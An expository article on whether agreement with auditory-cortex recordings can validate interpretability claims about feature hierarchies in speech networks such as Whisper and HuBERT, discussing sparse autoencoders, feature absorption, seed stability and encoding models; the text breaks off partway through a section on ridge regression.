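# Can agreement with the brain validate interpretability claims about feature hierarchies in speech networks?

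## Why interpretability researchers look to the auditory cortex

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a trained neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can name, called features, and to explain the network's behaviour in terms of them. Some researchers describe the features in speech networks as a hierarchy, in which early layers represent properties of the sound and later layers represent speech sounds, then words, then some of what the words mean. Neuroscientists give a broadly similar account of how the human brain processes speech, so it is natural to play the same recordings to a network and to a person and ask whether the two agree.

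Some researchers hope that agreement between speech networks and the brain will tell them about the networks as well as the brain. Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, compared the layers of speech networks with recordings from the auditory system, partly to make AI models easier to interpret. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, studied individual learned features rather than whole layers. They found that some features correlated with listeners' brain waves, and took this as a sign of alignment with human neural processing.

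### What a speech network takes in and produces

A speech network is a neural network trained on recorded speech. One example is OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts. This is called supervised training because the network always had a target text to match.

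Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments. It first converts each segment into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 80 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The bands follow the Mel scale, which is based on human judgements of pitch. Two convolution layers then combine neighbouring columns and halve the number of time steps. A stack of layers called the encoder transforms the result, and a second stack, the decoder, produces the transcript one piece of text at a time. In Whisper-small, the encoder has 12 layers, and each layer outputs a list of 768 numbers, called an activation, for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Interpretability researchers break activations into components, and neuroscientists compare them with brain recordings.

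In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained the base version of the model on 960 hours of English audiobooks without transcripts. Seven convolution layers reduce the raw waveform from 16,000 samples a second to one frame every 20 milliseconds. During training, spans of ten frames (200 milliseconds) are hidden, and the 12 layers above the convolutions learn to predict the missing content from the speech on either side.

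HuBERT learns without transcripts, so its training targets come from the audio itself, an approach called self-supervised learning. Hsu and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort frames into 100 groups by their acoustic properties, then trained HuBERT to predict the group number of each hidden frame. They repeated the training with 500 new groups, which they made by clustering the first network's sixth-layer activations. wav2vec 2.0 has nearly the same architecture but is trained to pick out the true hidden segment from a set of distractors.

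The group numbers are of little use in themselves. People use HuBERT for its activations, which they feed into other systems that recognise speech or speakers. HuBERT-base and Whisper-small both produce 768 numbers per layer every 20 milliseconds, so they represent sound in the same format even though they were trained on quite different tasks.

### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

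The obvious way to interpret a network is one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number. Early work on image networks took this approach with some success, but also found neurons with no single meaning, which researchers call polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous one, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

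The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. The directions overlap, but only a few concepts are present at any moment, so the interference stays tolerable. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

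$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation of $n$ numbers, each $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature for the current input. The number of features $m$ is much larger than $n$, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

If the hypothesis is right, a researcher who wants to read the network needs to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to do so. An early SAE article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presented the learned features as a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons, meaning that each comes closer to having one meaning. The SAE first encodes the activation and then rebuilds it:

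$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ turn the activation into $m$ numbers. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few, which leaves $\mathbf{z}$, the list of feature strengths. The decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, and column $j$ is the SAE's estimate of the direction $\mathbf{f}_j$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its strength, plus the offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. The columns form a dictionary, and one column with its strengths is a dictionary feature.

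Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small. In the standard version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term has anything to do with meaning, or with what the network's later layers do with the activation. Researchers hope that meaningful features will fall out of the combination of accuracy and sparsity.

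Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. Each dictionary has 6,144 features, eight times the width of the activations, and about 50 are active in any one frame. Some features detect laughter or whispering. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) applies such dictionaries to a practical problem, Whisper's tendency to produce text that nobody spoke.

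The case against neurons has weakened lately. Cammarata, who helped to make that case, now argues that the field misread the early examples. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also report that most neurons have one dominant function, though some are genuinely polysemantic. This work covers language and image models and may or may not carry over to Whisper and HuBERT. Still, it gives researchers more than one candidate for the feature basis, the set of directions used to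 describe an activation, so they need evidence that could favour one over another.

### From the ear to the language regions

Sound enters the nervous system at the cochlea, in the inner ear, and travels along the auditory nerve through the brainstem and midbrain to Heschl's gyrus. This ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe contains the primary auditory cortex. According to *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, processing up to this point amounts to breaking the sound down by frequency and time, roughly as a spectrogram does. In *Functional characterization of human Heschl's gyrus in response to natural speech*, Khalighinejad, Patel and colleagues (2021) recorded from eight neurosurgical patients and found that tuning to frequency declines and the representation of phonemes (the individual speech sounds of a language) grows from the inner rear end of the ridge to the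 outer front end.

The next large stage is the superior temporal gyrus, which runs along the outer side of the temporal lobe. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, Bhaya-Grossman, Leonard and colleagues (2025) recorded from 20 speakers of Spanish, English or Mandarin as they listened to their own language and to one they did not know. The gyrus encoded vowels and consonants in much the same way for both. The team compared the Spanish and English speakers on both of those languages and found that the gyrus encoded word boundaries and word frequency more strongly when the listener knew the language. So the region carries information about words as well as sounds. An fMRI study of 101 people, *Evidence for hierarchical representations of written and spoken words*, places a response related to syllables in the middle of the left superior temporal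 gyrus, and one related to whole words about two centimetres further forward and somewhat lower.

The language network is a set of areas beyond the auditory regions, in the frontal and temporal lobes and mostly on the left. It responds to written as well as spoken language and, according to *The Extended Language Network*, retrieves words and combines them into larger meanings.

Responses further along the auditory pathway also tend to depend on longer stretches of sound. Li and colleagues estimated that responses in the auditory nerve and midbrain, which they simulated, depend mostly on the last 100 milliseconds, compared with about 200 milliseconds in Heschl's gyrus and 300 or more at some sites in the superior temporal gyrus. The cortical hierarchy is the proposed order of processing from primary auditory cortex through the superior temporal gyrus to the wider language regions. Neuroscientists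 dispute how strictly serial it is, and *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* reports feedback from meaning to the processing of speech sounds.

### What the recordings measure

No method records every neuron along this route in a living listener. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys the methods in use, four of which matter most for speech.

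| Method | What it measures | Resolution in space | Resolution in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Millimetres, over the whole brain | One scan every 1 to 4 seconds |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages on the scalp | Low, since each sensor picks up many sources at once | Milliseconds |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields just outside the head | Low, though usually better than EEG | Milliseconds |
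| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | Voltages on the surface of the cortex, under the skull | Millimetres, but only where surgeons placed electrodes | Milliseconds |

These differences limit what a comparison can show. A two-second fMRI scan spans a hundred successive HuBERT activations, so fMRI can show where in the brain a match lies but blurs anything as short as a phoneme. EEG follows the timing of a response closely but can hardly separate Heschl's gyrus from the superior temporal gyrus a centimetre or two away.

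ECoG does well on both counts, but it requires surgery. The participants are usually people with epilepsy, whose doctors choose where to place the electrodes to find the source of the seizures. *Stimulus-driven and behavior-driving activity along the cortical auditory hierarchy* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2026) used surface electrodes 2.3 millimetres in diameter, spaced 5 to 10 millimetres apart. ECoG studies of speech commonly analyse the high-gamma band (70 to 150 cycles per second) because its strength tracks the activity of nearby neurons.

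### Why the network's own evidence falls short

Researchers who train an SAE usually check how well it reconstructs the activations and whether its features have sensible labels. A language model writes each label based on inputs that activate the feature, and a test then measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity on other inputs. But a feature can pass both checks even if the network does not use it.

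Korznikov and colleagues showed this for reconstruction with artificial data. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave four SAE designs a dictionary of exactly the right size. When some features were common and most were rare, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%.

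They then trained SAEs on real language models, with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or held close to them. These SAEs explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones, and scored 0.87 on the test of labels, compared with 0.90. Most of the apparent success therefore did not depend on learning the parts that were supposed to contain the discovered features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, so there was no learned computation to find. In the larger models, the feature labels scored about as well as those from trained networks. Unlike features from trained networks, those from random networks tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment and did not become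 more abstract in deeper layers, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

Both studies used text models, but work on speech relies on similar checks. Aparin and colleagues, for example, report reconstruction error and machine-written captions among their tests. Brain recordings appeal to researchers because nobody used them to train Whisper, HuBERT or the SAEs, and the cortex has to make sense of the same sounds. They reason that if a feature were only a by-product of how an SAE was fitted, it would be surprising to find it in a listener's brain activity.

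### The argument from agreement to validation

Brain alignment is any measured agreement between network activations and brain recordings. It may concern a whole network, the order of its layers, or a particular set of features, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Evidence meets the stronger standard of validating a claim about features if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. An argument from alignment to the validation of a feature hierarchy needs five premises.

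1. The hierarchy claim is definite enough to compare. It specifies which features come earlier and which later, and in what respect, so that a brain recording could agree or disagree with it.
2. The cortex has a known hierarchy. Neuroscientists have established the order of processing independently of the networks, and it can serve as a fixed standard.
3. The measure of agreement responds to the features themselves and not only to the space they span. If a researcher described the same activations with a different set of directions, the score would change.
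4. The agreement would be unlikely if the features were artefacts. Features that came only from the SAE's training, or from general properties of recorded speech, would match the brain less well.
5. Agreement with a brain bears on what the network computes. The presence of something similar in a listener's cortex is a reason to think that the network uses the feature to produce its output.

Anyone who accepts all five can treat a close match between a set of features and the cortex as confirmation that the features are real and that the researchers described their order correctly.

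## What a claim about a feature hierarchy asserts

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three different properties of a speech network. For the vowel "ay" in "day", some mean that early layers represent the frequencies in the sound, later layers the vowel, and still later layers the word. Others mean that a learned dictionary places a general vowel feature before a feature for "ay". "Hierarchy" can also mean that "ay" is a kind of vowel, so the vowel feature is active whenever the "ay" feature is. Each property can hold without the others, and evidence from the brain may be relevant to only one of them.

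### Three claims and what would make them false

| Claim | What it is about | The vowel in "day" | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer order | Successive layers of one network | Frequencies, then "ay", then "day" | The word becomes readable in an earlier layer than its vowel |
| Dictionary nesting | The items of one dictionary, trained on one layer | "Vowel" in an early block, "ay" in a later one | "Ay" comes before "vowel", or the order changes when researchers retrain the dictionary |
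| Parent-child relation | A pair of features | "Vowel" is active whenever "ay" is | "Ay" is active in frames where "vowel" is not |

A claim about layer order needs a criterion other than whether information about the vowel is present, because the waveform already contains everything a listener needs to identify it. Layers can differ in how easily a simple classifier identifies the vowel from the activation, including for voices not in its training data. A researcher can test this on the whole activation without training an SAE, so a claim about layer order could be true of Whisper even if every feature in a particular dictionary were an artefact.

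Dictionary nesting exists only where the training method creates it. The features of an ordinary SAE have no order, so swapping features 12 and 5,000 would not change what the SAE does. Aparin and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT, so their dictionaries provide no evidence for or against a claim about nesting.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines the parent-child relation exactly. One feature is the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. This definition is strict, because "vowel" is not the parent of "ay" if even one frame activates "ay" without "vowel". It is also broad, because a feature for "someone is speaking" is active during every "ay" and so counts as a parent too, even though it is not related to "ay" in the way that "vowel" is.

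Premise 1 of the argument from alignment to validation requires a claim that a brain recording could contradict. Layer order meets this requirement, because the order of the layers can agree or disagree with the order of the cortical regions. A parent-child relation could meet it if, for example, some recording sites responded to all vowels and others only to "ay". Dictionary nesting has no obvious counterpart in the cortex, because it runs from general to specific, while the cortical hierarchy runs from sound to meaning. Primary auditory cortex is tuned to particular frequencies, and a frequency is hardly a more general category than "vowel". Comparing Matryoshka features with fMRI, as researchers have done for language models, therefore requires a further assumption about which end of the dictionary corresponds to which end of the cortical hierarchy.

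### How a Matryoshka SAE learns its order

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. For example, the dictionaries might consist of the first 384 features, the first 1,536 and all 6,144.

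1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the full dictionary, and a sparsity rule sets most of the strengths to zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the first 384 features alone, and the training program records the squared error.
3. The decoder rebuilds the same activation from the first 1,536 features, and then from all 6,144, with a new error each time.
4. The program adds up the errors and adjusts the weights to make the total smaller.

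In symbols, with $\mathbf{d}_j$ for column $j$ of the decoder matrix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m_i \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of nested sizes and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard extra term that discourages features from falling permanently silent. Bussmann and colleagues either fix the sizes in advance or draw new ones at random for each batch.

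A feature in the smallest part of the dictionary affects every error in the sum, while one near the end affects only the last. The first 384 features have to reconstruct every sound as well as they can without the rest of the dictionary. A vowel feature is useful in a large share of speech frames, so it reduces the error more than a feature for "ay". Training therefore tends to place the vowel feature first, and narrower features then fill the remaining places.

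Some ordering will therefore appear whatever the data contain. Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a real hierarchy, a tree in which each feature could occur only together with its parent. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree's features almost exactly. In one version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations, all 3,200 features were equally common and occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy to find. A Matryoshka SAE still has nested parts when trained on such data. It explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features, while a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, recovered 99.9% of them.

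So a Matryoshka dictionary that runs from general to specific is poor evidence that the network is organized that way. It would be better evidence if independent training runs consistently placed the same vowel feature ahead of the same "ay" feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee this, because the constraint keeps early features general but different runs may not learn the same ones.

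### Splitting and absorption

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce two main ways in which ordinary SAEs distort hierarchies. The first is feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into specific ones as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one vowel feature, and a larger one might have a separate feature for each vowel and none for vowels in general. The network may still use the general concept, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for it. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when a dictionary was doubled in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

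The two levels, with "vowel" at the top and the individual vowels below, depend on the dictionary sizes the researcher chose, and different sizes would have put the levels somewhere else. Someone comparing the two dictionaries could easily mistake these levels for a hierarchy in the network. Feature composition can produce a similar illusion. If "ay" and a high-pitched voice often occur together, an SAE can use one feature instead of two by learning "ay in a high-pitched voice", which looks like a child of "ay" even if the network represents vowel and voice separately.

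Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the network represents "vowel" and whatever distinguishes "ay" from other vowels with orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{a}$. During an "ay", the activation contains $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{a}$. A faithful dictionary has a feature for each direction, both active with strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. The SAE can reduce the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$ by giving the "ay" feature the combined direction $(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{a})/\sqrt{2}$ and switching the vowel feature off. The "ay" feature then reconstructs the activation just as accurately on its own, with strength $\sqrt{2}$. Training also favors absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active features, because switching one feature off makes room for another.

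The result is a vowel feature that responds to every vowel except "ay". By Chanin and colleagues' definition, "vowel" is then not a parent of "ay" in the dictionary, even though it is one in the network.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with only four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also found the effect in Gemma-2-2B, a language model. One dictionary feature appeared to detect words that begin with S fairly well, but it did not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" activated instead. This feature contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and it activated strongly enough to make up for the component's small size. Switching the feature off impaired the model's ability to name the first letter, and a further test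 traced the effect to that component. The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they examined, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not remove it.

In speech, then, a parent-child test can fail for two reasons. The network may not treat "ay" as a vowel, or the dictionary may have absorbed one feature into the other. Chanin and colleagues could tell these apart because they had trained a separate classifier for first letters and measured what happened to the model's output. They could not have done so from co-activation alone.

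Matryoshka training reduces the problem. An early feature has to work without the later ones, so leaving its exceptions to them brings little benefit. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on SAEBench, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Matryoshka dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B showed much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs. They reconstruct activations slightly less well. SAEBench's developers ran it on more than 200 SAEs, and Aparin and colleagues note that a better balance of sparsity and accuracy did not always bring better results on practical tasks.

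### Whether the same features return

If the features of a speech network are real, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Aparin and colleagues tested this for HuBERT by training SAEs with different random seeds. Each SAE was trained on activations from roughly 2,800 hours of audio. About 40% of the activations came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds.

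To match the features of two dictionaries, they compared when each feature was active. For features $a$ and $b$, the intersection over union is

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of frames in which both are active}}{\text{number of frames in which at least one is active}}$$

A feature counted as recovered if it overlapped with some feature in the other dictionary by more than 0.5. Two equally common features reach that level when they share about two-thirds of their active frames. Two unrelated features, each active in 1% of frames, would overlap by about 0.005, so chance would hardly ever produce a match.

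The table gives the number of HuBERT features, out of 6,144, that had a match on 500 recordings of read speech.

| Where the match was sought | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second seed, same layer | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| The next layer in this table | 92 (1%) | 258 (4%) | 453 (7%) | 1,466 (24%) | – |
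| Whisper, same layer | 50 (1%) | 95 (2%) | 65 (1%) | 125 (2%) | 180 (3%) |

Aparin and colleagues summarise their result as more than 50% of features staying consistent across seeds, but among the layers listed, only layers 10 and 12 pass that mark. The share also depends on the audio. It reached at most 44% on environmental sounds, and on music it passed 50% only at layer 10. For Whisper, they compared the finished SAEs with earlier stages of the same training run, which is an easier test than a new seed.

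The weak results for early layers are a problem for claims about layer order that rest on dictionary features. Such a claim needs acoustic features at the bottom of the network as well as phonetic ones further up, but at layer 1 a second SAE recovered only one feature in fifteen. This also makes the figures for neighbouring layers hard to interpret. Only 92 layer-1 features reappeared in layer 4, but because most layer-1 features did not reappear in a second layer-1 dictionary either, the low count is not clear evidence that HuBERT transformed its representation between the two layers.

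HuBERT and Whisper share very few features at any depth. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objective. That seems reasonable, though comparing only same-numbered layers may also miss shared features that occur at different depths. Seed differences cannot explain much of the gap at layer 12, where two SAEs trained on HuBERT with different seeds shared 3,164 features, while the HuBERT and Whisper SAEs shared 180. A claim about features therefore has to specify the network, the layer and preferably the dictionary.

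The measure may be too harsh, because it ignores how strongly a feature responds. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used SAE features from codecs, networks that compress audio, to identify English accents. Most of the information lay in which features were active in two codecs with a more phonetic representation, while more of it lay in how strongly the features responded in two more acoustic codecs. If early HuBERT layers are like the acoustic codecs, two dictionaries could contain similar information and still score poorly on overlap, although their individual features would still differ. Korznikov and colleagues also list sensitivity to the random starting point among the known weaknesses of SAEs for language models, so the problem is not specific to speech.

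### What the features respond to

Some dictionary features follow speech sounds. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE on the final layer of HuBERT and found a small group of features that consistently coincided with phonetic events. Aparin and colleagues attempted a fuller account of the last layers of Whisper and HuBERT. Using 1,000 recordings with marked phoneme timings, they gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On 1,000 test recordings, the labels identified the phoneme correctly in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT.

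Those percentages are less impressive than they look because a frame counted as correct if any one of its active features had the right label, and wrong labels carried no penalty. About 50 features are active at once. If all 50 had labels drawn at random from 40 phonemes, at least one would be right in about 72% of frames. The true chance level depends on how many of the active features have labels, and Aparin and colleagues don't report a chance level.

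The procedure also cannot find parent features. A general vowel feature would be active for "ay", "ee", "oh" and other vowels, so no single phoneme would account for half of the frames where it is active, and it would get no label. Because the team labelled only layer 12, the result also does not show whether phonemes emerge gradually through the network.

Their vowel-removal test comes closer to showing whether "ay" has features of its own. They used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, where A is pronounced as the vowel in "day". They ranked HuBERT's layer-12 features by how well each one separated A from the other vowels, deleted them in that order, and retrained a classifier after each deletion. After they had deleted 1,152 features (19% of the dictionary), the classifier could barely recognise A, but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27%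 were gone.

This is evidence that HuBERT's information about "ay" is partly separate from its information about other vowels. The information about "ay" is also spread over far more features than the idea of an "ay feature" suggests. The number of features that must be deleted depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, deleting 160 to 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues consider that figure too optimistic, because the penalty may stop the classifier from using information that is still there. Their unpenalised classifier had more features than training examples, and its fitting was unstable. Neither version tests the parent-child relation, because a feature shared by all vowels does not help tell them apart.

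The scattered evidence on layer order does not show a sequence from sound to phoneme to word. In HuBERT, Aparin and colleagues found features for whispered speech in layers 1 to 5 and for laughter in layers 1 to 6. In Whisper, they found features for laughter in layers 1, 6 and 9. Features that mark where speech begins and ends appeared both early and late in the two networks. Between layers 6 and 7 of Whisper, features that separate speech from other audio in individual frames became more common, while those that do so over whole recordings became much rarer.

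The team also found the 100 features that best predicted when Whisper would detect speech in a recording that contained none, and shifted their strengths in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% on average across three datasets, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Shifting the features three times as far nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, defines the error differently and reports a fall from 72.63% to 14.11% for Whisper-small.

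Steering is better evidence than labelling because it shows that these directions affect the output, but it does not show that the SAE found the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to a language model's behaviour, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A group of 100 features can push an activation in a useful direction even if no feature in it corresponds to anything the network computes.

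### Tests on random networks

A stricter control is to remove all learned computation, as Heap and colleagues did with language models. They suggest two possible reasons why their random networks had high label scores. The input may already be a mixture of sparse features, which a random network largely preserves, or the random network may itself make the activations sparser.

The first possibility is serious for speech because a recording of "ay" has a characteristic pattern of frequencies before any network processes it. A network with random weights could preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to learn a feature that responds to "ay" and is correctly labeled. Aparin and colleagues used only fully trained networks, so their results do not show how many of the phoneme labels they would also have found in a copy of HuBERT with random weights.

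Heap and colleagues did find that features grow more abstract with depth only in trained networks, which is a result about layer order. They measured abstractness by the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Entropy is low if the feature responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. This result comes much closer to validating a hierarchy than a high label score does, because the pattern was absent in networks that had not learned one. A speech version might measure how evenly an "ay" feature responds across speakers and neighbouring sounds at each layer of a trained network and a random copy.

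*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that the whole field should adopt controls of this sort. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because the usual analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper proposes treating an interpretation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with explicit alternatives. The same warning applies to comparisons between networks and brains, which could inherit false positives from both interpretability and neuroscience.

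### The case for reading neurons directly

Many of these difficulties arise because an SAE is a second network with its own training, size and seed. Several researchers now argue that interpretability can do without SAEs. They work with the neurons inside each layer's MLP block, the part of the layer that processes one position at a time. Aparin and colleagues decomposed the layer's output, which is a different set of numbers.

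Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons. In InceptionV1, an early image network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He attributes this to the architecture and weak tools. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that 90% of neurons have one main function, most of the rest have two related functions, and only 2 to 4% of the total are still unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single concept.

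Other results support parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, which weakens one of the main reasons for training SAEs. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If that were also true of speech networks, researchers could compare layers in a shared set of directions instead of matching separately trained dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap's companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that selected neurons steered language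 models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In reply to the sparsity result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and counted the neurons each one needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. Individual neurons may be readable but still too numerous for anyone to follow what a large network does with a single token.

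Working with neurons avoids the SAE's seed and the question of dictionary nesting, since neurons within a layer have no order. It still leaves open which concepts are parents and which are children. Cammarata found that smaller image networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car. By analogy, a small speech network might have a vowel neuron where a large one has a neuron for "ay", so the levels of the hierarchy would depend on the size of the network instead of the size of the dictionary.

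Nearly all of this evidence comes from text and images. One relevant result for speech comes from the same vowel experiment on HuBERT. Aparin and colleagues added SAE features one at a time, starting with the most informative, and needed only one or two to recognise a vowel accurately. One or two of the 768 numbers in the original activation were also enough, so the SAE had no clear advantage over HuBERT's original coordinates on that test. However, those coordinates are not MLP neurons, and the sample was small, with five people reciting the alphabet.

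## How encoding models predict brain recordings from network activity

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain recordings from a description of what the person heard. The description can be a spectrogram, the activations of one HuBERT layer or the feature strengths from an SAE, and the rest of the procedure is much the same for each. According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), a successful prediction means that some of the information in the description is also present in the brain region being predicted. But a layer that outputs 768 numbers could predict a region well even if most of what it represents has no counterpart there.

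### The procedure

*Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used encoding models to compare ECoG recordings from the public Podcast dataset with Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, another self-supervised speech network.

1. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to half an hour of the radio programme *This American Life* while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The team kept 1,268 electrodes and reduced the high-gamma activity at each one to four values a second, or 7,200 values in all.
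2. They fed the same audio to each network. Every quarter of a second, they saved each layer's activation for the latest moment of sound, having given the network up to 30 seconds of audio leading up to it.
3. They compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which replaces a long list of correlated numbers with a shorter list that keeps most of the variation (here 95%).
4. They cut the half hour into five unbroken blocks. For each layer and electrode, they fitted a regression on four blocks, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every block.
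5. They correlated the predicted activity with the recorded activity.

The score is usually Pearson's correlation, $r$, which is 1 if the prediction rises and falls exactly in step with the recording and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Testing on new data matters because a regression with hundreds of weights can fit the noise in its training data almost perfectly and still fail to predict new recordings.

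The procedure is the same for fMRI, except that researchers fit a regression for each voxel, the small block of tissue that is the unit of a brain scan. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels.

### Ridge and Lasso regression

Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the recorded activity at one electrode, with one value per time point. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be a table with a row for each time point and a column for each number in the activation. The regression looks for a list of weights $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, one per column, that makes $\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ close to $\mathbf{y}$. Both of the usual methods add a penalty on the weights to discourage the regression from fitting noise:

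$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}_{\text{ridge}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{X}\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_2^2$$

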